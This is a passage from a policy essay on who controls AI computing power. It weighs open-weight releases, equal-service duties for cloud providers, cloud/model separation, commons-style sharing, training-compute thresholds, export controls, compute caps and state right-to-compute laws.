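Eight H100s would cost about $272,000 at their 2022 launch price, or between $15,800 and $25,900 a month to rent in October 2026. H200s cost more. A hospital or newspaper could afford this, but few individuals could, so most people who use such a model will send requests to a company that runs it. They still benefit because any cloud company can offer the same weights, and a customer who loses one provider can switch to another.

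Some users would still be able to run far more copies of the model than others. A university with eight chips can run one copy, while a company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of success, attempts are independent, and someone can check the answers. The university's one attempt will probably fail. The company could make 500 attempts at once, with a better than 99% chance that at least one succeeds, and still have 12,000 copies for other work.

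The company may also have better scaffolding, private data, and engineers who can adapt the model. And the public has no right to the next release. In Epoch AI's data, the strongest open-weight models come mainly from Chinese companies, which can stop releasing weights. Alibaba released the weights of a leading Qwen model in July 2025 but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service in March 2026.

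### Should developers stop releasing dangerous weights?

The main objection to open weights is that anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards, and the weights can't be recalled once released. Open models lag by four months on average, which also limits how long defenders have a dangerous ability to themselves. Anthropic gave its first outside partners a Mythos-class model in April 2026. If open models were four months behind in hacking, criminals could have had a comparable model by August, before Anthropic let its ordinary customers look for software flaws. The lag in hacking may differ from the average, but the example shows how quickly restrictions on one company's model could lose their value.

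Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from such short lags. They argue that governments cannot keep capable AI in a few hands for long, because the knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. Trying to, they say, would require intrusive controls and leave society dependent on a handful of companies whose failures would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse. For example, a request for a polite email doesn't show whether the email is part of a fraud. Email filters, browsers and banks have more information and can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message.

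The argument for releasing model weights is strong for fraud and fairly strong for hacking, because defenders can repair software. It is weaker for biology, where defences take years to build and a single failure could kill a great many people. These defences include checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. A reasonable compromise would be to release most weights but hold back those of any model that substantially helps amateurs make biological weapons, at least until better defences exist. It would be hard to decide who should test the models, because a developer that sells hosted access has a commercial reason to find its rivals' open models dangerous.

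### Making companies serve everyone

Railways and telephone companies in many countries have long had a duty to serve customers on equal terms. The same duty for cloud companies would mainly help businesses that depend on a competitor. Under such a duty, OpenAI could not have stopped supplying Cursor just because a rival had bought it. OpenAI would have needed a reason that applied to any customer, such as unpaid bills or misuse.

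This duty would not create more chips. If a provider has 1,000 chips free and customers want 3,000, some customers will go without, whether the provider allocates chips by price, queue or lottery. A regulator would also have to compare secret contracts that differ in length, size and reliability. And the duty would have to let providers refuse likely attackers, which would give them an excuse to refuse others. Published criteria and an independent appeal would limit that abuse.

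The EU has gone furthest in this direction. Its Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the Digital Markets Act, which forbids certain large platforms from treating their own services better than their rivals'.

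Separating cloud and model businesses would be more drastic. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and can move chips between its customers and Google DeepMind. If a government split the company, DeepMind would have to rent its 1.58 million H100-equivalents as other customers do. The cloud business would have less reason to favour DeepMind, which would lose its early access to Google's chips.

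Regulators have broken up companies in this way before. The United States split AT&T's local telephone networks from its long-distance business in 1984. The closest attempt in AI was much smaller. After winning a case against Google over its search monopoly, the US Department of Justice proposed making the company sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped the proposal in March 2025 because it feared unintended consequences.

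Separation would probably give independent developers a fairer chance, but the same few cloud companies would still own most of the chips. Marciniak notes that customers can have a choice of many models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. A combined company can also be cheaper and easier to use. He considers competition enforcement necessary but not sufficient, and would add public research capacity, systems that work together, and a right to challenge decisions.

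### Could users govern compute themselves?

The people who use compute could also decide how to share it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) bases this proposal on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains from adding another animal while everyone shares the damage. Ostrom found that communities had managed many fisheries, forests and irrigation systems successfully for centuries.

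The successful communities tended to agree on who could use the resource, match what members took to what they contributed, and let most of those affected help change the rules. They also tended to monitor one another, punish small offences lightly and settle disputes at little expense.

A group of universities could run a cluster in this way. Suppose 20 universities each pay for 50 chips and agree that each can use up to 200 in a busy month if it uses fewer later. Each would occasionally get access to a much larger machine than it could afford. If one university kept taking more than its share, the others could reduce its allowance before expelling it. Sharing works well as long as the universities don't all have the same deadline.

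NAIRR and EuroHPC, which Garrido-Merchán counts among existing attempts to pool compute, are closer to public services than to Ostrom's examples. Users of NAIRR's new centre will be able to give advice through a forum, but the government and its partners control the resources. For models, the BigScience project came closer to Ostrom's examples. Its volunteer researchers jointly built an openly licensed language model, though on a supercomputer lent by the French government.

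The main difficulty is that somebody has to buy the chips and replace them every few years, whereas a community that manages a fishery is looking after something that already exists. User governance therefore seems most useful for deciding how to share public or jointly owned compute, and it is unlikely to produce a competitor to OpenAI.

### Why governments regulate compute

A government that wants to limit frontier AI could try to control data, algorithms or chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give several reasons to focus on chips. Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can stop someone from getting a physical chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials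 can count the chips and measure how fast they are. Finally, a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so governments have few suppliers to supervise.

Sastry and colleagues also caution that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and that badly designed controls could invade people's privacy or concentrate power. They would exclude small-scale computing from controls.

These properties also apply much better to a new training run than to a finished model whose weights are already public.

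### Do training thresholds still work?

Several laws require extra scrutiny of AI models based on the number of operations used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also add models below this threshold. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. President Trump revoked a similar US federal reporting rule in January 2025.

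Epoch AI's estimates show how poorly these lines now separate strong models from weak ones.

| Model | Training operations | Capabilities Index | Above EU line (10²⁵) | Above California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No | No |
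| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 was trained with little more than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi and scored about the same. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but the differences are large enough that a threefold error would not change the conclusion. If Kimi's developers trained it on answers from larger models, some of its ability may come from those models, and the estimate does not include their compute.

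Legislators could lower the compute thresholds. If the EU set its threshold at 4 × 10²⁴ operations, its rules would presumably cover both Kimi and DeepSeek-V3.2, but also many weaker models from smaller developers. As training methods improve, legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the rules would cover more and more small developers.

Neither threshold counts the operations used to run a finished model, unless they are used to train a model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active weight for each token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights at a time, so each token takes about 64 billion operations. A company that produced a trillion tokens a day would perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for training, in just over five months. It could use those operations to run many copies of a modest model at once, or to improve the model's answers by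 giving it longer to reason.

Training-compute thresholds are still a simple way to decide whom to examine first, because the largest training runs are easy to find and their owners can afford the paperwork. A good rule would combine the threshold with tests of what a model can do and a measure of how much compute a company uses for inference. Developers who illegally hide a training run would be harder to catch, particularly as the runs needed to build a capable model get smaller.

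### Export controls and caps

Export controls limit access by country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed the rules repeatedly. A rule issued in January 2025 would have limited exports to most countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. In January 2026, the government began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, capping the number relative to sales in the United States.

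These controls seem to have reduced China's share of compute, though smuggling, foreign rentals and Huawei's chips have weakened them. They cost American companies sales and give China a strong reason to build its own industry. Such controls can also fail by measuring the wrong thing. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay below an American limit on arithmetic speed. The H20 does only about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but it moves data from memory faster, so it is much more useful for running models than its arithmetic speed suggests. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision a few months later.

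An export control strengthens one government's position relative to another's, and it gives the exporting government influence over its allies, which need the same chips. It does not help a shop owner in Ohio or a student in Shanghai who cannot afford a frontier model.

Some researchers would go further and cap training everywhere. In 2025, members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The treaty would prohibit a new model like Kimi K2.5, so small developers would lose about as much as large ones. Its supporters accept this because they want to stop the technology from advancing rather than share it. The treaty would be very difficult to police because 16 H100s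 fit into two servers.

A cap could instead limit how much compute one company may have, though none of the laws described here does this. If a government let no company own more than a million H100-equivalents, Google would have to sell about 4 million, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to give up any because they rent nearly all their chips. If the cap applied to use instead, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together would have to give up about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, based on their use at the end of 2025, or roughly 9% of what was running at the time.

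Those chips would go to whoever could pay for them, perhaps Meta's advertising business or a foreign developer. A company might also split into several firms that cooperate closely. Any fixed cap would soon be out of date, while a cap set as a share of the world's total would require a reliable count, which does not yet exist.

### What does a "right to compute" protect?

Some American legislators want to make it harder for governments to impose such limits. In April 2025, Montana became the first state to pass a right-to-compute law, according to State Policy Network, a group that campaigns for these laws. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

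"Government" here means the state of Montana and its counties, cities and other local bodies. The act expressly leaves federal law in place, so American export controls still apply. It also does not bind companies, so it does not help a resident whose AI provider closes her account. Nor does it help a resident who cannot afford a computer.

Montana's act defines computational resources broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms and services, with no limit on size. It refers to "citizens' fundamental rights", but its definition of government actions covers restrictions on any owner and the people the owner invites to use the equipment. A company with 100,000 chips could therefore claim the same protection as a student with a laptop, and would have more money to pursue the claim in court. If the state tried to cap the size of clusters, the company would have a strong basis for a lawsuit.

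The state can still regulate, and the act lists fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres among the interests that may justify a restriction. The act also requires a risk management policy when certain AI systems control critical infrastructure, but the operator only has to write it after deploying the system. The bill's original title referred to "shutdown capabilities", which legislators replaced with the risk policy.

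New Hampshire's legislature sent a similar bill for further study, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, supports the bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) because it would make restrictions hard to justify in court. A bill had also been introduced in Ohio.

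These laws address a real danger, since a state that could forbid critics to run their own models would have considerable power over them. Someone with eight chips and an open-weight model is harder to silence than a customer of a hosted service. But a law could protect such people without protecting large cloud companies in the same way, for instance by covering only clusters below a certain size.

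### Who else does each measure strengthen?

Almost every measure that limits the largest users of compute also changes what governments and newcomers can do.

| Measure | Largest companies | Newcomers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Lose almost nothing, and may sell the chips | Get a little compute | Chooses who receives it |
| Open weights | Lose some power over price and terms | Get a model but no chips | Can no longer withdraw the model |
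| Equal service | Cannot turn away rivals without good reason | Get a more secure supply | Judges which refusals are fair |
| Training threshold | Can easily afford the paperwork | May have to pay the same fixed cost | Learns more about strong models |
| Cap on compute | Must sell chips or stop growing | Can bid for what others give up | Decides who gets exemptions |
| Right to compute | Gain protection against state limits | Gain the same protection, but no chips | Finds new limits harder to impose |

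One source of conflict is that the fixed cost of obeying a rule takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. If testing and reporting cost $5 million a year, that would equal 0.01% of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, but 10% of a start-up's $50 million budget. A revenue threshold like California's avoids much of this problem, but it exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Governments could instead pay for small developers' tests, perhaps on public compute.

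Exemptions are a harder problem. A government that capped private clusters would probably exempt its army and intelligence services, and perhaps the companies that work for them. It could then become the largest user of compute while nobody else was allowed to catch up. Since a government already has police and soldiers, the cap might make a coup by its leader easier, even though it would make one by a company harder. A cap would be safer if the same limits applied to public agencies, and if a court and the legislature could check how much compute the agencies had and what they used it for.
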